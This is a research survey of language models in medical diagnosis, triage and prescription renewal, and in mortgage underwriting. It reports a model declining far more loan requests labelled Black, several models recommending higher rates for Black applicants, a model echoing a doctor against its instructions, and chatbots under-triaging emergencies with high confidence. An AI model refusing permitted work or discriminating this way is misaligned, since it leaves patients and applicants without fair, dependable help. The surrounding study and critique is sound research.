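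The company behind Doctorina, a medical product built on language models, ran the study, and Doctorina scored highest, at 82.0%. The company had an obvious interest in that score, but less in the general models' scores. The cases are invented, so "correct" means only that an answer agreed with the case writers. When the researchers ran Doctorina a second time, its first diagnosis changed from right to wrong or the reverse in 22 of the 150 cases, the kind of inconsistency that Rabanser and colleagues found in other agents. The models and the doctors also tended to fail on the same cases. All five AI systems got eight cases wrong, and in seven of those every doctor who saw the case was wrong too, so a second opinion from another model or a doctor would have corrected almost none of them.

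*KlinikeBench* (2026) tests whether a model can do the work around a diagnosis, including asking the essential questions and using the required software tools. Claude Opus 5.5 diagnosed 90.7% of cases correctly but met every requirement in only 28.8%. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, was equally accurate at diagnosis and had the highest rate of meeting every requirement, 29.4%. Across 31 models, the averages were 73.6% for diagnosis and 13.4% for meeting every requirement. Most of the shortfall came from failures in tool use. GPT-5.3-codex, for example, diagnosed 84.4% of cases correctly but completed the required tool use in only 8.7%. A hospital could still use such a model to advise a doctor who does the rest of the work, but could not let it run the consultation alone.

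Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) describes an evaluation of several models on 29 short cases. The models were strong on the final diagnosis but weak at the earlier steps of building a broad list of possibilities and keeping it open as information arrived. A model that settles on an answer early will score well on a test whose cases always contain enough information to find the answer, but it may do worse with a patient whose early symptoms fit several illnesses.

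### Errors graded by harm

An accuracy score counts a missed cold the same as a missed case of meningitis, though missing meningitis is much worse. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that grades a model's advice by the harm it could do. Its 100 cases come from questions that primary-care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists, with details altered to protect the patients. For each case, three doctors independently rated a long list of possible actions, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug, on a scale from 1 to 9.

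An action is rated 9 if leaving it out could severely harm the patient, and 1 if carrying it out could. The benchmark counted a potential harm as severe only if all three doctors agreed. A language model then matched each plan against the list, and it agreed with doctors' matching about as well as the doctors agreed with one another.

The main score weights mild, moderate and severe items in the ratio 1 : 8 : 24. Suppose a case has four useful actions of mild importance and one whose omission could be severe. A plan that includes the four and misses the fifth covers 80% of the items, but its weighted coverage is only

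4 × 1 ÷ (4 × 1 + 24) = 14%

The researchers average this coverage figure, called recall, with precision, the weighted share of the plan's recommendations that the experts approved. They chose the ratio because it gave a stable ranking of models, so it is not an estimate of how many mild harms equal a severe one.

In the latest version of the study, Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before they answer. Following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. For comparison, the researchers calculated that a doctor doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases.

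That last figure complicates the advice to prefer models that abstain, because abstaining protects a patient only if someone else then takes up the question. In these cases, a model that declined every question would be as dangerous as doing nothing, and more dangerous than any model tested.

A recommendation can also be harmful without containing a hallucination. In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced skin cancer had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab and wanted to continue the drug. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested a cautious second attempt, with a slower infusion and drugs to dampen the reaction. Its answer contained no invented facts about the patient and even warned of a worse reaction. Checking its facts against her record would not have revealed the mistake, which was one of judgement.

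Omissions are harder still to catch. A doctor who doubts an invented test result can open the chart and see that it isn't there. When a plan leaves out a necessary test, the doctor has no false statement to check and has to think through the case again to notice the gap. The more reliable the model usually is, the less inclined a hurried doctor will be to do that.

Some models omit much more on certain subjects than on others, which an average over all subjects would hide. *IatroBench* (2026) rates the harm from omissions on a scale of 0 to 4. In one scenario about harm reduction, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.2 over five attempts, while three other models averaged 0.2 and Anthropic's Opus scored 0. GPT-5.2 scored 0 in several of the benchmark's "golden hour" scenarios.

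The harm rates from NOHARM are not rates of injury. Its strict grader often marked an action as missing when the plan only implied it. Many omissions also concerned counselling and follow-up, which both models and doctors may have left out because they seemed to fall outside the request. With only 100 cases, even a system with no severe errors could have a true rate of up to about 3%, by the 3/n rule. Wu and colleagues added ten variants of each case, with changes that should not affect the advice, but these are not independent trials. Every model performed worse on the variants.

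Such benchmarks are slow to build because they need human experts, but there is reason for caution about letting language models grade harm by themselves. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which describes a system in which several models score medical answers together, cites an earlier study that found almost no agreement between different models' absolute scores, although each model was consistent with itself. NOHARM's automatic grader has a simpler task, because doctors have already decided which actions are harmful and it only has to find them in the text.

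These benchmarks all test advice, and their rates don't carry over to software that summarises a patient's notes. Summaries need two measures. The hallucination rate is the share of a summary's statements that the record doesn't support, and the omission rate is the share of the record's important facts that the summary leaves out. A developer can lower the hallucination rate by making summaries shorter, but this tends to raise the omission rate. If a vendor reports only hallucinations, the hospital doesn't know how often important facts are left out, and omissions are harder than hallucinations for readers of the summary to check for.

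### Doctors with a model

Doctors may not improve when they use a model that does better than they do. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested this in a randomised trial in late 2023, with GPT-4 and 50 doctors. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Doctors with access to it had a median score of 76% and those with conventional resources 74%, which was not a statistically significant difference.

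These percentages are shares of the points available on six written cases, not shares of patients diagnosed correctly. The marking scheme awarded points for plausible illnesses, for evidence for and against them, and for next steps. The final diagnosis was worth only two of the 19 points, so a doctor could choose the wrong illness and still score 89%. The result shows that GPT-4 wrote fuller answers than the doctors, but it is weaker evidence about which of them would have treated more patients correctly.

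The researchers suggested that the doctors had gained so little because they lacked practice in questioning the model. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, therefore changed how doctors worked with it. They instructed a version of GPT-4 to analyse each case independently, compare its conclusions with the doctor's, point out disagreements and criticise both. Seventy doctors worked on the same six cases as in the earlier trial. Some saw the model's opinion first, and others gave their own answer before seeing it.

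Doctors who saw the model's opinion before answering scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the model's opinion. The model alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from either group's score with its opinion. Some of the second group's improvement may have come from looking at the case again, but that would not explain why the first group scored above 75%.

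The averages don't show how often consulting the model made a doctor's answer better or worse. Among the 146 cases in which the model gave a second opinion, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps, the part of the answer that would affect the patient, rose in 52 and fell in 12, or about one in twelve. When it fell, it usually fell by a single point.

The order of opinions also influenced the model. Its list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases when it had already seen the doctor's answer, compared with 3% when it went first. The model sometimes followed the doctor's view despite instructions to ignore it. A second opinion that copies the first adds little, and it misleads a doctor who takes the agreement as confirmation.

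One doctor in the trial caught the model hallucinating a fever. The case gave the patient's temperature as 99.6°F, below the usual threshold of 100.4°F. When the doctor objected, the model revised its answer to say that the patient had only felt feverish. The correction took one sentence because the case included the temperature and the doctor had read it.

A specialised product did not help more. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports on a randomised trial of Prof. Valmed, a language model that European regulators have cleared for medical use. In the trial, 82 doctors in Germany and Norway each diagnosed three rare conditions from published case reports. They put the right diagnosis first in 33.3% of cases with the product and 35.0% without it. They took 94 seconds per case with the product, compared with 206 without it.

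The tool had little to add, since on its own it was also right in 33.3% of cases. GPT-4 had at least outscored the doctors in the earlier trials. The time saved is a benefit if accuracy holds, but a trial of this size could easily miss a modest loss of accuracy. The doctors' confidence is more worrying, because an overconfident doctor is less likely to order the test that would reveal a mistake. Before they consulted Prof. Valmed, the doctors gave their diagnoses an average confidence of 39% and were right 22% of the time. Afterwards their confidence was 57% and their accuracy 33%, so the gap between the two grew from 17 points to 24.

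Overall, the trials up to mid-2025 show a small benefit. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Feuerriegel, 2025), a meta-analysis of 15 studies with 498 doctors, found an improvement of 0.20 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average doctor with a model would do better than about 58% of doctors without one.

The NOHARM researchers tested a newer model in a trial with 101 generalist doctors in the United States. Each doctor wrote treatment plans for two cases without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI improved the plans, but doctors with GPT-5.4 still scored below leading models working alone. Many barely used it, and those who did sent an average of 1.8 messages per case. In the transcripts, GPT-5.4 often suggested appropriate actions that the doctors left out of their plans. If the doctors had added all its suggestions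 to their own plans, they would have outscored both the model and their actual results, because they and the model had omitted different things.

This suggests that it is better to have the doctor write a plan and the model list what might be missing than to ask the model for the diagnosis. The doctor can judge each suggestion in seconds, and the list can help catch omissions, the most common kind of severe error in the benchmark.

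A hospital might also save time by reviewing only some of a model's outputs. ESC's *Clinicians need to review only half of LLM outputs* (2026) reports that reviewing half preserved diagnostic accuracy in the SCOUT trial, which was presented at a cardiology congress in August 2026. Accuracy alone would not justify the policy, because the unreviewed half could contain the few errors that do severe harm. The hospital would have to grade a sample of those outputs by harm before it stopped reading them.

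## Diagnosis in use: clinics, patients on their own and device rules

Tests on written cases and old records can't show what happens when people use a model's advice. Large studies since 2024 have examined this under very different levels of supervision. In Nairobi, a model checks trained clinicians' notes. In Britain, researchers had members of the public consult chatbots about symptoms with no clinician to correct them. In Utah, an AI system renews prescriptions without a doctor's approval.

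### Alerts during a consultation

Penda Health runs primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see most of the patients. Penda built AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officers' notes. Whenever an officer finishes a field, such as the symptoms, diagnosis or medicines, the model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern, yellow marks advice that the officer can open or ignore, and red opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. The officer still makes every decision.

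Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the AI tool. A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from a random sample of visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 31.8% | 11.3 |
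| Choosing tests | 10.3% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 13.9 |

The two columns together imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%, so most errors remained with the tool in use. The doctors also found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of the visits where the model's last rating of the diagnosis was green.

Patients did not report a clear benefit. When Penda phoned them eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fewer than 40% responded. Patients' feelings about a visit are also a poor measure of its quality. Those who had received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%).

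The error ratings have weaknesses too. OpenAI employees co-wrote the study, and the company selected the doctors on the panel. When two doctors rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than chance. The doctors judged the care from the notes, and the tool prompted clinicians to write longer notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care.

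The tool made little difference until clinicians acted on its alerts. In the first month, treatment errors fell by 4.3%, which was not statistically significant. Penda then made the alerts more reliable and encouraged staff to use them, and the share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. One infant in the AI group died during the early period. The model had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and a check of the child's breathing. The software did not yet display red alerts reliably, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

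A later randomised trial gives better evidence about patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 Penda clinical officers to work with or without the tool in 2025. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinical officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not.

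After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but this result was not statistically significant. The raw failure rate was higher with the tool. Adjustment probably reversed the result because the two groups of patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the largest clinic, officers with the tool saw 1,088 patients in the trial and those without it saw 401. The researchers estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

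As in the earlier study, the notes improved. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds that experts considered the care appropriate were 74% higher with the tool for diagnosis and 71% higher for the treatment plan. Better decisions may have had little effect on the main outcome because treatment rarely failed in either group. A rare success would also barely change an average. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a Nairobi clinical officer credits the tool with helping her catch an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. According to Agweyu and colleagues, a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions.

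The experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and ignored it in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinicians' response unjustified in 716 cases. Clinicians following bad advice can explain only a few of those cases, since only 42 alerts were unsafe or inappropriate, so the larger problem was that clinicians did not make full use of good advice.

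In this arrangement the model reviews the clinician's work, which costs only about 4 cents per patient plus the clinician's time. In the earlier study, the median consultation took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, but in the trial consultations took about 11 minutes in both groups. At that cost, even a small benefit would justify the tool if it does no serious harm. An independent review linked none of the trial's deaths or hospital admissions to the tool, but by the 3/n rule, finding no such harm in 4,693 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 1,600.

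### Why a correct model can leave its user wrong

A patient at home has no clinical officer to judge whether a chatbot's advice makes sense. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues, an Oxford-led team, tested how well people manage on their own by giving 1,298 UK adults written scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

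The share of cases with at least one relevant condition fell at each step between the model and the user's decision:

| Stage | Cases with a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| The model reads the full scenario and answers alone | 94.9% on average |
| The model mentions one while talking to a user | 66–73%, depending on the model |
| The user includes one in the final answer | less than 34.5% |

People who used a chatbot did worse than the control group, whose odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

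The first loss occurred because the model had only the information the user typed. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the opening message left out important information. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later. A doctor would ask about missing symptoms, because patients often don't know which ones matter. Some users also asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which steered the model away from other explanations.

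The second loss occurred after the model had given a correct answer. It suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct. Of the conditions users put in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, so users were hardly better than chance at picking out the right suggestions. Unlike a doctor, a layperson has little means of ruling out a suggested condition.

The models also made mistakes of their own. Two users described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Even when given the full scenario, the models chose the right course of action only 56.3% of the time. Users chose it in less than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group. The models usually identified what might be wrong, but were much less reliable at judging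 how urgently the patient needed help.

Common ways of testing models did not predict these failures. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on relevant medical exam questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. When the researchers replaced the participants with language models that played patients, the simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. This is a reason for caution about studies that rely on simulated patients, including the test of Polish primary-care cases by Nkansah and colleagues.

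Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024, and today's chatbots have more medical knowledge. That alone would not solve the problem, since the older models already identified a relevant condition in nearly every case when given the full scenario. A chatbot would have to prompt users for missing symptoms and make its main recommendation hard to overlook. Researchers would then need to test whether real users make better choices with it.

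### Urgent cases

The most dangerous error a symptom chatbot can make is under-triage, advising less urgent care than a patient needs. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 60 cases and ran each in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race and whether a relative played down the symptoms. In 33 of 64 replies about emergencies (52%), the tool advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

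That figure comes from four cases of only two conditions, severe asthma and a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The tool made no such errors in 128 replies about strokes, severe allergic reactions and two other textbook emergencies. In one asthma case it identified a sign of failing breathing and then explained it away, which is an error of judgement rather than a hallucination.

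The format of the test also affects the result. Ramaswamy and colleagues told the tool to choose one of four letters and not to ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave six other models one version of each of the same four emergency cases. The models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original instructions, 50% when they answered natural messages in their own words, and 21% when they had to answer those natural messages with a single letter.

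All the errors in the free-text answers were recommendations to get care the same day, which the graders had to count as "within 24–48 hours" because the scale had no closer category. Many answers also told patients to go to an emergency department if they had a further symptom, and a one-message test can't show what would have happened next. The 52% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies. The advice may still have been unsafe, since even a few hours' delay can be dangerous in severe asthma. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself.

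*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, July 2026) tested three newer chatbots on 150 questions about breathing and lung problems, which they answered in free text. Doctors graded the answers without knowing which model had written them. On the 50 questions that called for immediate emergency care, ChatGPT-5.5 understated the urgency of 8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. ChatGPT-5.5's 8% represents four errors, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 19%. When the researchers asked all the questions again, the clinical advice was consistent 94% of the time for ChatGPT-5.5 and 85% for Grok 4.1.

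A chatbot's confidence would not show which emergencies it had missed. For *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), researchers asked each chatbot to rate its confidence in its triage of written psychiatric cases. The chatbots reported high confidence in 95.6% of their ratings. These included the ratings for all 23 emergencies that they under-triaged, so sending only low-confidence cases to a person would have caught none of those 23.

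Separate safeguards can be unreliable too. In one of Ramaswamy and colleagues' cases, a patient described suicidal thoughts, and ChatGPT Health showed a link to a crisis line in all 16 replies. When the researchers added normal blood test results, which did not make the patient any safer, it showed the link in none of the 16 replies.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah announced a 12-month pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic questions patients with chronic conditions and can renew their prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls it the first state-approved programme of its kind in the country. According to the law firm Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, no clinician takes part in real time,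 and the system may only renew existing prescriptions. A clinician has therefore already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug.

*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an analysis from Stanford, counts 192 drugs that Doctronic's AI may renew, while Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives 191, including psychiatric medicines and birth control. The website techdatorom's *Utah becomes first state to pilot AI for prescription renewals* (2026) lists controlled substances, pain medicines, ADHD treatments and injectable drugs as excluded. According to the Stanford analysis, physicians check the system's decisions at first. Utah has promised not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to its contract, which weakens one way of holding a prescriber to account.

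Even a routine renewal can be wrong, because the patient may have become pregnant, started another medicine or developed a side effect. Drug Topics (2026) reported the objection that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone who wants more lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, but the system can't. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the pilot should require access to the patient's health record. Without the record, the system can't check the patient's answers against an independent source, so a patient who forgets to mention a kidney problem may get a renewal that a doctor would refuse.

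A wrong refusal can also do harm, because a patient who runs out of medicine may stop taking it. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take prescribed medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States. That figure supports making renewals easier, but it does not show how many of these deaths the pilot could prevent.

The results so far are favourable but limited. TechTarget reports that, in the first five months, the physicians who reviewed the system's recommendations agreed with most of them. Doctronic says its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time, according to Deseret News (2026). High agreement is easy to achieve when most requests are safe. If doctors would refuse two requests in every 100, a program that approved everything would agree with them 98% of the time and catch none of the dangerous cases. Utah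 would need to report separately on the requests that doctors refused, including how many of them the system had approved and what happened to those patients.

By the 3/n rule, showing that fewer than 1% of renewals are unsafe takes about 300 error-free reviews. If each of the 192 drugs needs its own test because its risks differ, the total rises to about 57,600 reviews.

The pilot also bypassed the people who normally oversee prescribers. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. If the state extends the pilot, fixed triggers for handing a case to a doctor, such as a new symptom, a pregnancy or an overdue blood test, would be safer than relying on the model's confidence.

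### When the software is a medical device

In the United States, software intended to diagnose or treat disease is generally a medical device, and its maker must follow Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules. A 2016 law exempts decision-support software that meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information such as notes and test results, and must advise a health professional, not a patient. It must also let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that the professional does not "rely primarily" on it, a phrase the law firm Hooper Lundy quotes from the statute.

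The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026) explains how the agency interprets these conditions. An analysis in the National Law Review says that the software should describe its data, methods, testing and limitations in plain language and show the patient information relevant to the recommendation, so that a clinician can review the basis of the advice. The FDA also considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is, since a clinician in a hurry may not have time for that review. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency has not defined which decisions count as time-critical.

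If Penda's tool were sold in the United States, its advice on routine prescriptions might qualify for the exemption, because it gives a reason the clinician can compare with the notes and a guideline. An alert that a child needs oxygen immediately would be less likely to qualify. The test is more useful against errors a clinician can see, such as an invented allergy, than against omissions, which leave nothing to review. The exemption also depends on whether the software is designed to allow review, so a product can meet this condition even if busy clinicians seldom check its reasons.

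Chatbots for patients can't use this exemption, because they do not advise a professional. The FDA guidance notes that software for patients may still be a device under the agency's other policies, but Covington criticises the guidance for not addressing consumer tools and AI. Whether a product counts as a device depends largely on the use the company intends. Ramaswamy and colleagues object that people use these chatbots to decide whether to seek care even when a disclaimer says the product is not for diagnosis, and suggest that such tools may need safety tests before release. A state agreement like Utah's can suspend state rules but not federal device law.

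The European Union has no equivalent exemption for advice that a clinician can review. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnosis or treatment falls into at least class IIa, the second-lowest main risk class. It moves to class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. From class IIa upwards, an independent certification body must assess the product before the maker can sell it, and the EU AI Act adds further requirements. European law thus gives more weight to the harm an error could cause, while the American exemption depends largely on whether a clinician could catch the error. The trial of Prof. Valmed, a certified product, showed that certification does not guarantee a benefit.

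No regulator is publicly known to have approved a language model to diagnose patients without a clinician. The FDA has allowed other kinds of AI to do so, including IDx-DR, which it authorised in 2018 to check photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the result. IDx-DR looks for one disease in one kind of image, so its maker could measure how often it missed the disease and how often it raised a false alarm. A general chatbot accepts any complaint in any wording, and its error rate on one illness is a poor guide to its error rate on another.

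## Loan approval: unequal recommendations and the duty to give true reasons

IDx-DR's maker could measure its errors because it does one narrow job, and most automated lending relies on software that is narrow in the same way. A credit-scoring model takes a fixed list of facts, such as income, debts and past missed payments, and estimates the chance that an applicant will fail to repay. The traditional form is logistic regression:

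log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of default, each x is a fact about the applicant, and each β is a weight fitted to past loans. Each product βx is one fact's exact contribution to the result, so a lender can read the reasons for a refusal from the formula.

Many lenders now use XGBoost, which adds up the results of many small decision trees. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, built an XGBoost model and a logistic regression model from 39,239 past loans by the online lender LendingClub. At the best cut-off, XGBoost flagged a share of defaulters 40 percentage points higher than its share of good borrowers. For logistic regression the difference was 29 points. XGBoost has no single weight for each fact, so lenders use tools such as SHAP, which estimates how far each fact moved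 an applicant's result from a baseline.

### Where a language model enters

Alongside a scoring model, a lender can use a language model to extract figures from payslips and bank statements, or to draft the credit memo, the summary that a loan officer reads before deciding. The language model can also recommend a decision or write the letter that explains one.

Each job has its own typical error. If the language model invents a number for an illegible income figure, as in Lonkar's example, the scoring model will process that number correctly but produce a wrong score. A memo can leave out a bonus that would have made the loan affordable. A recommendation can be biased even when its facts are right.

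Public figures don't show how many lenders use language models for each job. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) cites surveys by the Bank of England and McKinsey in which 75–80% of firms used AI, but they count every kind of AI. Half of the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used. Bowen and colleagues chose mortgages as a test because the law on them is strict and was probably in the models' training data, so any bias that appeared there could also appear in less regulated work. They do not expect lenders to hand mortgage decisions to an off-the-shelf chatbot.

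### The same application with a different race

American lenders must report their mortgage applications to the government, which publishes most of the details. Bowen and colleagues drew 1,000 real applications from 2022. The public records leave out credit scores, so the researchers tested each application with scores of 640 (fair), 715 (about average) and 790 (very good). They also varied whether the applicant was labelled Black or white, giving six versions of each application that were otherwise identical. They asked each model whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate.

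For GPT-4 Turbo, their main model, they fitted this equation to the 6,000 answers:

approval = β_S × score + β_B × Black + a constant for each loan

"Black" is 1 or 0, and the score is measured in standard deviations of 61 points. The constant absorbs everything else about the loan, so β_B compares each application only with its own copies. The estimates were 0.043 for β_S and −0.085 for β_B. In other words, 61 extra points raised the chance of approval by 4.3 percentage points, and the label "Black" lowered it by 8.5. Dividing one effect by the other expresses the gap in credit-score points:

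0.085 ÷ 0.043 × 61 ≈ 120

An earlier version of the study, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024), gave this 120-point figure as its main result. The latest version, from August 2025, gives 52 points, an average over several models. Both figures are correct, but neither applies to every model.

The 120-point figure also depends on the assumption that a better score helps both groups equally. When the researchers dropped that assumption, 61 extra points raised approval by 1.9 percentage points for white applicants and by 6.7 for Black applicants. On those figures, a Black applicant with a score of 715 would need about 77 more points (0.085 ÷ 0.067 × 61) to match a white applicant with the same score. The resulting score of 792 is slightly above the highest one tested. The gap is still very large, but 77 points is a better estimate than 120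 for an average applicant.

The eight models were Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus from Anthropic, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, and four from OpenAI: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4 and two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. All eight proposed higher interest rates for Black applicants. Approvals varied more. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo approved 58% of applications, while the smaller Llama 3 approved all of them. Auditors who checked only approvals would have found no racial disparity in that Llama model, even though it proposed higher rates for Black applicants.

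Claude 3 Opus often declined to answer. It gave a usable reply to nearly all the applications labelled white but to only 74% of those labelled Black, and its longer replies often objected to the mention of race. When it answered, it approved Black applicants 9.8 percentage points less often than white applicants. Even if a person took over the cases it declined, Black applicants would have had to wait for a decision more often.

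A higher interest rate can cost a borrower a lot even when the lender approves the loan. The average gap in the rates GPT-4 Turbo recommended was 35 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), and for applicants with a credit score of 654 it was about 47. On an average loan of $334,000, a Black applicant with that score would pay 5.88% instead of 5.41%, which is roughly $99 more a month, or $35,700 over 30 years.

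Hispanic applicants also did worse, but by a smaller margin than Black applicants. GPT-4 Turbo approved 70-year-olds 1.6 percentage points less often than 30-year-olds and gave them interest rates 17 basis points higher. The researchers found no significant difference between men and women.

### Names, places and actual repayment

A lender would rarely tell a model an applicant's race, so the researchers also removed the label and added names that most Americans associate with Black or white people. For applicants with distinctively Black names, the model recommended approval 1.3 percentage points less often and interest rates 10 basis points higher. In another test, the researchers gave the model only the applicant's city. It recommended rates 6 basis points higher for the city with the largest Black share of residents in each state than for the city with the smallest, but the difference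 in approvals was not statistically significant. These gaps are much smaller than those from the explicit label, but closer to what would happen in practice. Names and cities can also indicate wealth, so the gaps may not come from race alone.

A lender might defend a higher rate if it reflected a higher risk of default. To check whether it did, Bowen and colleagues matched 1,000 approved loans to repayment records from Freddie Mac, a company that buys mortgages from lenders. When the model wasn't given the borrower's race, its rates showed no significant racial gap after adjustment for credit score, debt and size of deposit, and neither did real lenders' rates. When race was included, the model's rates were 43 basis points higher for Black borrowers after the same adjustment, although these borrowers were no more likely to fall behind on payments.

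The repayment comparison has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, which is large when only 9.7% of all the borrowers fell behind. The sample also leaves out everyone lenders refused. The comparison doesn't support the higher rates, but it can't prove that the two groups carried equal risk.

In the same data, the borrowers the model gave higher rates to did fall behind more often, so the model had some skill. But once the researchers accounted for credit score, its rates no longer predicted late payment. The lender already had that score and could use it without a language model.

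It is fairer to compare a language model with existing loan software than with a perfect lender. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) studied confidential records of American mortgage applications, many of which go through automated systems that are not given the applicant's race. These systems approved minority applicants less often because those applicants tended to have lower credit scores and larger debts. Such risk factors explained most of the difference in lenders' refusal rates. The remaining gap was 1 to 2 percentage points, part of which came from risks the researchers couldn't observe. A lender that replaced such a system with GPT-4 Turbo and gave it the applicant's race would have added a gap several times as large.

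### Attempts to remove the bias

Bowen and colleagues then told GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias". This closed the gap in approvals and cut the gap in interest rates from 35 basis points to 14. A second instruction, to comply with fair-lending law, removed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the rate gap. A bank's lawyers would probably have preferred the second wording, which is a good reason to measure what an instruction does before relying on it. The researchers tested both instructions only with explicit race labels, so the results don't show whether either would help when the model infers race from a name.

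Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, also gave language models mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's race, and found larger racial gaps than those recorded in human lending. They looked for the bias inside the model by tracing how information about race passed through its layers, the successive steps that each turn the previous step's output into a new set of numbers. They then applied a control vector, a fixed set of numbers that shifts the model's internal state in a chosen direction, to weaken the influence of race.

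The control vector reduced the racial gaps by 33% on average and by 70% at best, without harming the model's overall performance. The method needs access to the model's internal numbers, which a bank that rents a commercial model doesn't have. Its advantage over an instruction in the prompt is that it acts on the computation that produces the bias, so it doesn't depend on the model following the instruction.

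A model with no racial gap could still be bad at predicting who repays. *Accept or Deny?* (Azime, Kanubala and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on loan data from Ghana, Germany and the United States, using several ways of turning each row of a data table into text. The format changed both how well the models predicted and how fairly they treated different groups, and some formats that improved prediction made the unfairness worse. A scoring model doesn't depend on text format, because it receives the numbers directly. Showing the language models a few solved examples improved their predictions by 5% to 60%, but the effect on fairness varied between datasets.

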